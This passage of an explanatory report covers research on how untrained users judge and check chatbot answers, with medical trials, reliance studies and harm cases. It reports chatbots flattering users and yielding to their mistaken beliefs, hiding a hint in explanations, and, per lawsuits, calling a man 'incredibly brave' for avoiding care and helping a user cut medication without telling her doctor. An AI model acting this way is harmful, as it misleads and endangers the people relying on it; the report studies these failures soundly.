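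Extra detail from users did not always improve the model's suggestions. In two of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the user supplied more information. In two others, it focused on a single incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia". Some users recovered from errors like these. Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the symptoms of renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, but the user guided the conversation to the right conclusion.

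Part of the gap between the models' performance alone and in conversation may come from what users asked. The researchers asked the models to name conditions, whereas some users mostly asked yes-or-no questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" A chatbot could answer that question correctly without mentioning the condition in the answer key.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often test medical models on exam questions, but the scores would not have predicted these failures. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the trial's conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well users did with the same model and scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than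 20% of its users answered correctly.

Simulated patients were little better as a guide to how real users would do. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use lay language and act as if it had no medical knowledge. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the human users on both measures. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

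The simulation also did not reliably predict which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on level of care, human users scored only 2 to 3 points higher, and for naming conditions the two sets of scores were unrelated. A different simulator might match people more closely, since the researchers tried only one model and one set of instructions. Still, the result is a reason for caution about later experiments that replace people with simulated patients.

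### Newer models

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and developers had replaced all three models with stronger ones before the results appeared. It covered common conditions that participants might recognize, and no participant was frightened or in pain. Someone with real symptoms can check a sore spot when a chatbot asks about it, but may be too unwell to read a long reply. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but leave open whether their users would do better.

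As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with human users and models from 2025 or 2026, so the size of the gap for current chatbots is unknown. Tests without human users show mixed results. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models, which had to request clinical facts one at a time before giving a diagnosis and a treatment. Newer models generally did better, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 68.1%. Every model was weakest at weighing competing explanations, where the average score was 43.6%, compared with 66.6% for the diagnosis itself. A chatbot with this weakness is less able to help a user choose between its suggestions.

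*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) compared older and newer versions of four products on single messages about mental health. The newer version was more accurate for Gemini Pro (by 25.0 points) and Grok (by 6.8 points), but less accurate for Claude Sonnet (by 5.4 points) and GPT-5 (by 2.7 points).

### How seldom models ask first

Current models still tend to give advice before they have the facts. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-BENCH*, rebuilt 500 cases from medical conversations and patients' messages so that the patient's information arrives in one to three steps. At each step, the right response is to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment or send the patient to urgent care. The researchers ran 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 123 cases set aside for testing.

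At 74 steps in those cases, the right response was to ask, and the models did so 19.0% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised the share to 33.5%, but it also increased the most common mistake, recommending a non-urgent appointment too early, from 35% of these responses to 42%. The models evidently respond correctly more often when the message lists danger signs. When the patient had already described an emergency, they recommended urgent care 73% of the time without the instruction.

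The 19.0% counts only replies whose main action, as classified by GPT-5.5, was to ask a question, so other replies may contain questions among their advice. When the researchers told ChatGPT that they felt dizzy and asked what to do, it gave self-care advice, then a long list of reasons to call an ambulance, and put its questions at the end. The benchmark also capped replies at about 225 words, which may have affected 14% of those written without the instruction and could have cut off some closing questions. Two human reviewers checked 120 of the classifications; one agreed with 95% of them and the other with 85%. The share of replies that ask any question may therefore be somewhat higher than 19%, but the order of a reply still matters because a dizzy person may stop reading after the first paragraph.

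In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua and colleagues examined whether models give advice before patients have answered any questions. In July 2026 they sent four vague opening messages, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning", to one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave self-care advice straight away. Many of the replies also asked questions in the same message, and 8 of the 12 asked at least three that were relevant to urgency.

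None of the three models responded to the vomiting message by asking about long-term illness or regular medicines. Later messages revealed that the patient had diabetes, had skipped an insulin injection and was breathing abnormally, which together suggest ketoacidosis. A patient who read only the advice about bland food might have closed the chat and gone to bed. The models gave premature advice when the complaint sounded harmless. When the opening message was "chest hurt", all three began with emergency warning signs and asked questions.

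When the researchers told the models to ask questions first, the early self-care advice no longer appeared in any of the 12 replies. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines. The researchers chose the four cases to illustrate the problem and ran each once per model and condition, so the counts are not an estimate of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

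### False details and leading questions

False details in a question can mislead chatbots about medicine as well as the news. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 300 medical queries that each contained one invented detail. The models treated the detail as real and elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of cases. HealthDay (2025) gives examples of the invented details, including a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a condition called Casper-Lew Syndrome, which one chatbot described as a rare neurological disorder with fever and neck stiffness.

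Omar and colleagues then added a one-line caution telling the model to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty. The average rate fell from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's fell from 53% to 23%. HealthDay advises readers to avoid made-up terms and to ask for validated information, but someone who has misremembered the name of a test won't know to avoid it. The caution would protect more people if developers put it into the chatbot's standing instructions. It is uncertain how often real users would benefit, because the experiment concerned support for clinical decisions and an invented syndrome is an unusual mistake.

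A false claim can also reach the chatbot in a document the user has good reason to trust. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a larger study, published in February 2026, in which researchers inserted one fabricated recommendation into real hospital discharge summaries and also tested health myths from Reddit. The models sometimes repeated the false claims from both sources, so a patient who pastes in a discharge letter cannot count on the chatbot to notice an error in it.

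A user who has already settled on an explanation can mislead a model without stating any false facts. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) turned 1,273 multiple-choice exam cases into conversations with a simulated patient. The patient described each case neutrally in one version. In the other, the patient believed one of the wrong answers and stressed whatever supported it, but still reported the evidence against it. With the biased patient, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, the rate expected from random guessing among four options.

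Zuo and colleagues also report that more than a third of each model's errors matched the patient's mistaken belief, which they take as a sign that the models were conforming to it. That figure alone is weak evidence. Each question had three wrong answers, so errors spread evenly among them would match the patient's belief a third of the time, and the researchers had chosen a plausible wrong answer as that belief. The fall in accuracy is better evidence because the cases were the same in both versions. When a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, made the diagnosis from the finished conversation, accuracy rose by roughly 10 to 39 points for most models, although some of that gain may reflect o1-mini's greater ability. All the models dated from 2024 or earlier, and the patients were simulated and unusually stubborn.

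Training may contribute to this tendency to agree. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, so if raters prefer replies that confirm their own views, the training rewards agreement. Zuo and colleagues' experiment cannot show how much of the effect comes from such training, because it varied the patient's message and did not compare differently trained versions of the same model.

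Other people's opinions can also influence the answer. In the borderline cases of the disputed ChatGPT Health test, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the odds of a changed recommendation were 11.7 times as high when a friend or relative played down the symptoms. Most of the changes were toward less urgent care. The odds estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), but even the low end is a large effect for a remark such as "my husband thinks it's nothing".

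## How untrained users judge an answer and whether they check it

Calibration is how closely a user's confidence in a chatbot's answers matches how often those answers are right. A user who is 90% sure of each of 30 answers is well calibrated if 27 are right, and overconfident by 30 percentage points if only 18 are.

Researchers often summarize such gaps as an expected calibration error. They sort the answers into groups by the reader's stated confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and weight each gap by the group's share of all the answers:

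calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose the overconfident reader is 50% sure of another 10 answers, and 5 of those are right. The error weights each group's gap between confidence and accuracy by its share of the 40 answers, so it is (0.75 × 0.30) + (0.25 × 0) = 0.225, or 22.5 points.

Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a reader can be well calibrated without it. Someone who is 70% sure of every answer from a chatbot that is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but has no idea which 30% to distrust. Researchers measure discrimination by how often a reader had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect discrimination gives 100%.

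### What the model's probabilities predict and what readers believe

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared readers' confidence in models' answers with the models' internal confidence in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. A model's internal confidence on a multiple-choice question is the probability it gives to its chosen option relative to the others. Chatbots do not normally display this number. In the first experiment, 122 people read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that each answer was right.

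The table shows how often a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one.

| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 78% | 59% |

The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, and very little of it reached the readers through the text.

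Readers were also overconfident about the multiple-choice answers, but the choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers picked questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of them and PaLM 2 on 50%. A person who knew roughly how often these models were right on ordinary questions would have looked overconfident here. The choice of questions does not explain why readers' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones so much less well than the models' probabilities did on the same questions.

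The participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. In the multiple-choice experiments, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The models were right on about half of all the questions, so people did tend to overrule them on questions where the models were less accurate.

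### Longer answers and expressed doubt

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The barest replies gave only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence. Readers had more confidence in longer explanations but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the barest replies.

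Participants were most confident in answers that began "I am sure", less confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and least confident in those that began "I am not sure". The researchers then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to agree. Calibration and discrimination both improved. Participants' own answers did not become more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not supply the right one. Unlike the participants, a person at home who doubts an answer could call a pharmacist.

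Expressions of doubt also need to accompany the answers that are more likely to be wrong. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI system's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites. Each verdict came with a percentage for the system's certainty. The researchers balanced high and low certainty across right and wrong verdicts, so the percentage didn't help participants tell which were right. Participants still used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and only 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. A chatbot that hedges at random would therefore discourage people from using correct answers as well as wrong ones.

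People may feel less doubt once they have an AI's answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happens even when the advice is wrong and people are paid for accuracy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 participants could consult an AI assistant while solving reasoning puzzles. Faulty advice made them less accurate than people without an assistant, yet consulting the assistant raised their confidence even when it led them to the wrong answer. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI answer "cognitive surrender".

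### How lay readers rate medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where physicians answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the AI answers, and the researchers classed 44% of these answers as low in accuracy. In one experiment, 96 lay people read a mix of AI and physician answers without knowing which were which. They judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the physicians' answers. They were about equally inclined to follow the advice in all three kinds of answer.

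The 87% may be less alarming than it looks because "low accuracy" was a broad class. It included any answer that three physicians thought might be accurate and the fourth thought was accurate, so some of these answers may have been sound. Rating the AI answers as highly as the physicians' was not clearly a mistake either, since six other physicians, who rated both sets without knowing their source, found no significant difference in accuracy. The small gap between 95% and 87% is stronger evidence of poor judgment. GPT-3 is a very old model, and newer ones make fewer errors, but readers without medical training may find the remaining errors no easier to spot.

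In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, a much smaller study of more recent models, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern. They had ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 30 questions from AskDocs, a medical forum on Reddit. Five physicians rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy, completeness and appropriate urgency, and lowest for potential harm. Ten lay people rated all three models favorably and similarly. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay readers to understand.

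Ten people with an average age of about 25 do not represent the public. Physicians scored medical accuracy and completeness, while lay people scored how trustworthy, usable and easy to understand the answers were, so nobody asked the lay readers directly whether an answer was accurate. The physicians flagged almost no hallucinations, so the lay readers' trust was mostly harmless in this sample. The study suggests that lay readers miss differences in quality between decent answers, but it is not evidence that they believe dangerous ones.

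### Doubting, checking and relying

Doubting an answer protects a user only if it changes what they do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the research and separates skepticism, verification and reliance. Skepticism is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, and reliance is letting it affect a decision. The parent of the feverish child might doubt the dose but give it anyway because the pharmacy is closed. Or they might ignore the chatbot without checking, and so reject a correct dose.

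Users can become skeptical because they notice a problem in the reply, such as a contradiction, or because they know that a certain kind of content, such as citations or policy rules, is often wrong. Untrained users particularly need this knowledge because a hallucination may look no different from a good answer. But Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the kind of content to see whether people become more careful.

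All 18 studies in the summary table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. So when a new design reduces reliance, researchers often can't tell whether people doubted more, checked more or checked better. General warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects in these studies. Satisfaction can't substitute for these measures, because in one experiment on choosing a car, people found AI search more satisfying than ordinary search even when their decisions were less accurate.

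### Measuring reliance in both directions

Overreliance is the share of wrong answers that people accept, and underreliance is the share of right answers that they reject. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 U.S. adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers and a prepared reply from a fictional chatbot named Theta. Theta was wrong half the time, but participants were not told this. The table shows what they did when Theta gave an answer without any explanation or sources, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

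| | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant gave the same answer | 207 | 241 |
| Participant gave the other answer | 101 | 67 |
| Total | 308 | 308 |

Overreliance was 241 out of 308, or 78.2%, and underreliance was 101 out of 308, or 32.8%.

Participants agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong because of how the questions were chosen. Kim and colleagues used questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed. Some participants would have given the wrong answer without Theta, but the measure still counts them as relying on it. The 78.2% therefore overstates Theta's influence and does not represent the rate for everyday questions.

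Measuring how well people judge answers requires both the overreliance rate (how often they accept wrong answers) and the underreliance rate (how often they reject right ones). Someone who accepts every answer has an overreliance of 100% and an underreliance of zero, but makes only five mistakes in 100 answers if the chatbot is right 95 times. With the same chatbot, someone who rejected right answers as often as Kim and colleagues' participants did would reject 31 of the 95 right answers.

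### Signs of overreliance in what people do

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded the steps that led up to users' final decisions, while most studies record only the decisions. The 77 participants, recruited from two universities, used a chatbot based on GPT-4 to rank survival equipment for the moon or a desert, summarize a scientific article, and plan a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each attempt. The researchers planted plausible errors in the chatbot's replies, including 11 in the article summary and 20 in the travel information, and instructed it to defend them.

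A browser extension logged every click, scroll, keystroke and paste. Software grouped similar 10-to-60-second stretches of this activity, and the researchers looked for groups whose members had kept many or few of the planted errors, or whose ranking had got worse with the chatbot's help. They found five patterns.

| Behavior | Higher overreliance | Lower overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Five or six pastes a minute, often whole paragraphs, unedited | One to three pastes a minute, sometimes edited afterward |
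| Starting (article, trip) | Pattern never seen | Read the task carefully first |
| Consulting (survival) | Returned to the chatbot for each item | Read the reply, then ranked the items alone |
| Editing (article) | Scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text | Changed particular words and sentences |
| Hesitating (survival) | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | Pattern never seen |

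Only nine people showed the hesitation pattern, but it is the most instructive because these users had noticed that something might be wrong. They took their doubts back to the chatbot that had made the error, although a search engine was available in the same window. One of their follow-up questions was "But there is no air on the moon?" One user explained their disagreement to the chatbot and reported that "it convinced me".

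Kim and colleagues found something similar in an earlier study, in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. Participants first answered questions with its help, then tried again using follow-up requests such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases, partly because ChatGPT had repeated itself, and fell in eight. Asking again verifies an answer only if the chatbot produces a source that the user then reads.

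The patterns that Liu and colleagues found are correlations. People in a hurry may paste more and check less, so the pasting itself may not cause the errors. The researchers also told participants to use the chatbot, and working to a deadline encourages shortcuts. The chatbot in the study refused to back down when challenged, whereas in ordinary use a model sometimes corrects itself. The researchers consider their data too limited to build a model that predicts who is relying too much on the chatbot.

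### What a check costs

People report more checking than researchers observe. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a chatbot tells them, 51% said they do so depending on the situation, and 11% said they never do. But in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT users clicked on its references about 12% of the time and hovered over them about 22% of the time. Rates on the other chatbots were lower, although satisfaction was high. In the Theta experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked every time they could. These figures do not prove that anyone exaggerated, because the studies involved different people and tasks, and some people may check in ways that click counts miss.

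Failing to check is not always careless. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) draws on earlier research to suggest that checking depends on its value, its cost and the stakes. A simple rule captures the idea. A check is worth making if

P(answer wrong) × P(check finds the error) × loss avoided > cost of the check

As an invented example, suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and acting on the error would cost $200. A check that finds 80% of errors is worth 0.10 × 0.80 × $200 = $16. If the check takes half an hour and the user values that time at $10, it is worth doing. If the user doesn't understand the source well and would find only 20% of errors, the same check is worth $4, less than the time it takes. Lack of knowledge can therefore discourage checking, even though the user faces the same risk. If the possible loss were $10,000, the poor check would be worth $200, and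 a call to someone who understands the subject would be worth far more.

The most obvious drawback of checking an answer is the time it takes. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), an interview study, concludes that a chatbot saves time only if asking the question, checking the answer and fixing it take less effort than the work they replace. One participant opened several chatbots at once to compare their answers. This is quick, but the chatbots may agree on a wrong answer because they learned the same error or fetched the same outdated page.

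The user also needs a source they can access and understand. It may be behind a paywall, in another language or available only by paying a solicitor. The person with the bailiff could probably find the council's web page on tax for empty properties, but would still have to work out which rule applied to a tenancy that had ended months earlier. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, participants who didn't check usually seemed to skip it because they didn't know enough about the subject. One participant, however, reported checking more when they knew less and when a mistake would matter more.

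Whether users check an answer also depends on how likely they think an error is. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who already trusted chatbots were less likely to check an answer elsewhere. Understanding how chatbots work did not make people check more, but it improved their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong.

### Why sources and explanations have different effects

A product can make checking easier by linking to its sources, or it can explain its answer. The Theta experiment tested these two features separately and together. Each participant saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

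| Theta's reply | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With source links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made users more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources increased acceptance of right answers less than explanations did, but reduced acceptance of wrong answers by ten points.

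The way the researchers produced the explanations partly accounts for this. They asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct, then why the wrong one was, and it wrote a fluent paragraph for each. An untrained reader who sees only one of these paragraphs has little to compare it with. Explanations also made people feel the matter was settled. Participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 71.4% of the time when a right answer came alone, and 28.2% of the time when it came with an explanation.

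An explanation may also leave out what produced the answer, so even a careful reader may not find the cause of an error. In another part of their study, Afolabi and colleagues gave three models medical exam questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time.

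Explanations sometimes reveal an error. Theta answered yes when asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. Participants needed no special knowledge to catch these contradictions, but they still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with one, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent explanation.

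Unlike an explanation, a source can contradict the chatbot's answer. Forty-five participants wrote that they did not follow Theta's answer when it conflicted with the linked pages. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked on a source were still usually wrong, but they answered correctly more often (37.0% of the time) than those who had sources but did not click (24.2%). Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because more careful people clicked.

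Links can also persuade people who don't read them. Some participants found answers more credible just because they had links, and 29 said they had gone against Theta when links were missing. Relying on the presence of links was fairly safe in the experiment, where the researchers found that all the sources were real and relevant, but it would be risky with some chatbots in ordinary use. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that chatbots can misrepresent a source or invent one, as ChatGPT-5.2 did in the rosacea test. The ten-point benefit is therefore probably close to the most that links alone can add.

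### Evidence inside the page

People look at evidence much more often when they don't have to leave the page. Warren and colleagues placed two evidence documents beside each of the AI system's verdicts, which participants could open with a click. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim they judged, and only three never opened any. Participants used the system's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong, so they distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones far better than participants in the Theta experiment did.

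The two experiments are not directly comparable. Warren and colleagues' participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research, but they never had to do the research, so being cautious took no extra effort. They also had up to five minutes per claim and were told to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable. Most importantly, every participant had access to the evidence, so we can't tell from the study how much of the good result was due to it.

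Among participants who saw no written explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. The explanations did not increase overreliance in this study, perhaps because readers could compare them with the documents. Participants who trusted the system more also tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less. Easier access gets people to read the evidence but doesn't give them the knowledge to judge it. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign of quality instead.

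### Asking for the user's guess first

Another approach, which designers call cognitive forcing, is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. For example, a chatbot might ask a user how urgent they think a symptom is before giving its advice. In a 2021 experiment on nutrition decisions, included in Blanchard and colleagues' review, Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance. The behavior logs are consistent with this, since people who kept few of the planted errors tended to study the task and form their own ideas before consulting the chatbot, though careful people may do that without being prompted.

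Liu and colleagues warn that forcing people to think adds effort and can lead them to reject good advice. In the camouflaged-soldier experiments, people who decided before seeing the computer's verdict also tended to rely on it too little. Blanchard and colleagues report that three other interventions, compared in a 2025 study by Bo and colleagues, also reduced overreliance in some conditions but did not generally help people tell good advice from bad.

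A first guess is useful when the user knows something relevant. A traveler who first guesses the price of a museum ticket may notice that the chatbot's figure is odd. A parent who guesses a dose may know too little for the guess to help, and may then defend it. Users should probably also leave the guess out of their message to the chatbot. In the simulated consultations with a biased patient, GPT-4o became less accurate when the patient pressed a mistaken explanation, so a user's wrong guess might mislead the chatbot too.

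### Rejecting good advice

People reject right answers often enough to matter. Participants rejected 32.8% of Theta's right answers when it gave no explanation or sources, and 20.1% when it gave both. Some said a one-sentence answer felt incomplete. Warren and colleagues' participants declined to use 26.6% of the right verdicts, although they could ask for more research instead of rejecting a verdict outright. In the Oxford trial, users often left out relevant conditions that the chatbot had mentioned. But when 16 people used ChatGPT freely in Kim and colleagues' earlier study, they went against a right answer in only one of 34 cases. Underreliance may be more common when people see a single fixed reply than when they can ask for more.

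People can also trust advice less because of its source. Shekar and colleagues found that physicians who knew which answers were AI-generated rated them as significantly less accurate than physicians' answers, while a separate group who did not know saw no significant difference. Lay readers trusted accurate AI answers more when a label attributed them to a doctor. Labeling answers as AI-generated is honest, but it may lead people to discount some good ones.

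The best design therefore depends on how often the chatbot is right. With Theta, which was wrong half the time, participants did best when they had sources and no explanation. If people reacted the same way to a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, adding an explanation to the sources would make them accept about 0.9 more wrong answers in every 100, but reject about 5.9 fewer right ones. Leaving out the explanation would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may well be true of a child's dose of medicine, but it is less likely to be true of advice to call an ambulance, where rejecting a right answer can be fatal.

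## How unchecked errors cause harm in health, court and money matters

### Table salt replaced with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was harmful, but he found advice only about cutting down on sodium. Having studied nutrition in college, he decided to try cutting out chloride instead, and he bought the bromide online. He went to an emergency department because he believed that his neighbor was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. He spent three weeks in the hospital and recovered.

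He had at first told the staff he took no medicines or supplements, so the doctors had to work out the cause from his blood tests. One clue was the anion gap, which is the sodium level minus the chloride and bicarbonate levels. It is normally positive, but his was 141 − (126 + 36) = −21. The hospital's chloride test also reacts to bromide, so the chloride reading was falsely high. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per liter, more than 230 times the top of the reference range.

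The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so they don't know what he asked or what it replied. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The doctors suspect that the answer the man read was about some other use, such as cleaning. If so, the answer may have been true, and the harm came from applying it to food.

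The chatbot could have prevented the poisoning by asking what the substitute was for. The man could also have prevented it by searching for the effects of eating sodium bromide, which would have turned up its toxicity. His nutrition studies may have made him less inclined to look. Bromism develops through long exposure, so even a search after several weeks would probably have spared him the worst of it. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to terms stating that the company's services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

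### Two lawsuits over medical advice

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026 over medical advice from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) quotes dated messages and hospital notes, but Winters' lawyers chose the excerpts, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

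On June 8, 2025, Winters became so dizzy during a sermon that he had to stop. An emergency crew examined him and thought he was stable. He spent most of the next five weeks in a recliner, and ChatGPT told him this was the right thing to do. It attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and suggested that his condition would become serious only after another eight to ten episodes. In July he mentioned tenderness in his groin, and it replied this was probably "not something dangerous". Hours later he called 911, and doctors found massive blood clots in both lungs.

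According to the complaint, the hospital doctors blamed the clots on his lack of movement, and one wrote that he did not have dysautonomia. They also thought smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness. If so, some clots formed before he started staying in the recliner, and the advice may have harmed him more by delaying a diagnosis than by keeping him still. The emergency crew's reassurance further complicates the case because it came from trained people who had examined him.

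The clearest chance to prevent the harm came on June 10. Winters was on the floor, too dizzy to walk, and sent ChatGPT a photograph showing how far he was from his recliner. ChatGPT explained how to get back into the chair. Telling him to see a doctor would have been good advice whatever the cause of the dizziness.

People around him could also have served as a check. His wife is a registered nurse, and members of his church thought he should go to the hospital. When he told ChatGPT what the church members thought, it replied that he was doing something "incredibly brave" that most people didn't understand. Some participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment made the same mistake by taking their doubts back to the chatbot that had caused them.

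The second suit concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy and died in 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). According to an AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), the schedule started at 400 milligrams of lamotrigine and was meant to reach zero, a reduction doctors considered unsafe.

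Wan used ChatGPT to write messages asking her doctor for a lower dose of an antidepressant. Dupré reports in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (2026) that Wan also asked it whether they could cut the pills "without telling the doctor". ChatGPT replied that she absolutely could and called this "self-initiated dosage adjustment", a term that several medical professionals told The New York Times they had never heard.

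Wan stated in her question that she meant to avoid a check by someone qualified. A chatbot could act on that statement without knowing anything about the drug, for example by declining to plan the change and offering to write to the doctor about it. A pharmacist could also have stepped in, but only if Wan had asked. A court must still decide whether the reduction caused her death. Dupré reports that Wan's medicines had become less effective around 2021 and that she was having seizures almost daily, so her risk was probably high before she reduced the dose.

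### Invented citations in court

Courts produce the fullest public record of errors by chatbot users, because judges write decisions about them. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually citations of nonexistent cases. It listed 2,184 cases worldwide on October 12, 2026, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Of the 1,492 U.S. cases, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

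A self-represented person might ask a chatbot for cases that support their argument and receive several that don't exist but have plausible names, courts and dates. If the person cites them in a brief and files it, the other side's lawyers or the judge may discover the error. It is easiest to catch just before filing, since looking up a case name on a free legal website takes a few minutes.

In *Grimmer v. Citibank*, a 2025 case in Minnesota, Citibank pointed out in its reply that several cases cited by the plaintiff did not exist. The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, admitted using an AI drafting tool and apologized. The judge declined to impose sanctions but dismissed the complaint with prejudice, so he can't bring the same claim again. In his entry on the case, Charlotin does not attribute the dismissal to the false citations, and the claim might have failed anyway. In *McNae v. ARAG Insurance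 Company*, decided the same month in Washington State, the court sanctioned the self-represented plaintiffs by striking the filing and ordering them to pay $100.

Penalties like this are unusual for people without lawyers. Of 29 entries involving such people that Charlotin lists from several countries in the first half of November 2025, 10 record a warning, 16 record no outcome, and only *McNae* records a monetary penalty, of $100. Lawyers face heavier penalties. Vaquill found a dollar figure above $1 in 158 of the U.S. entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000, although some of these sums are the other side's legal fees.

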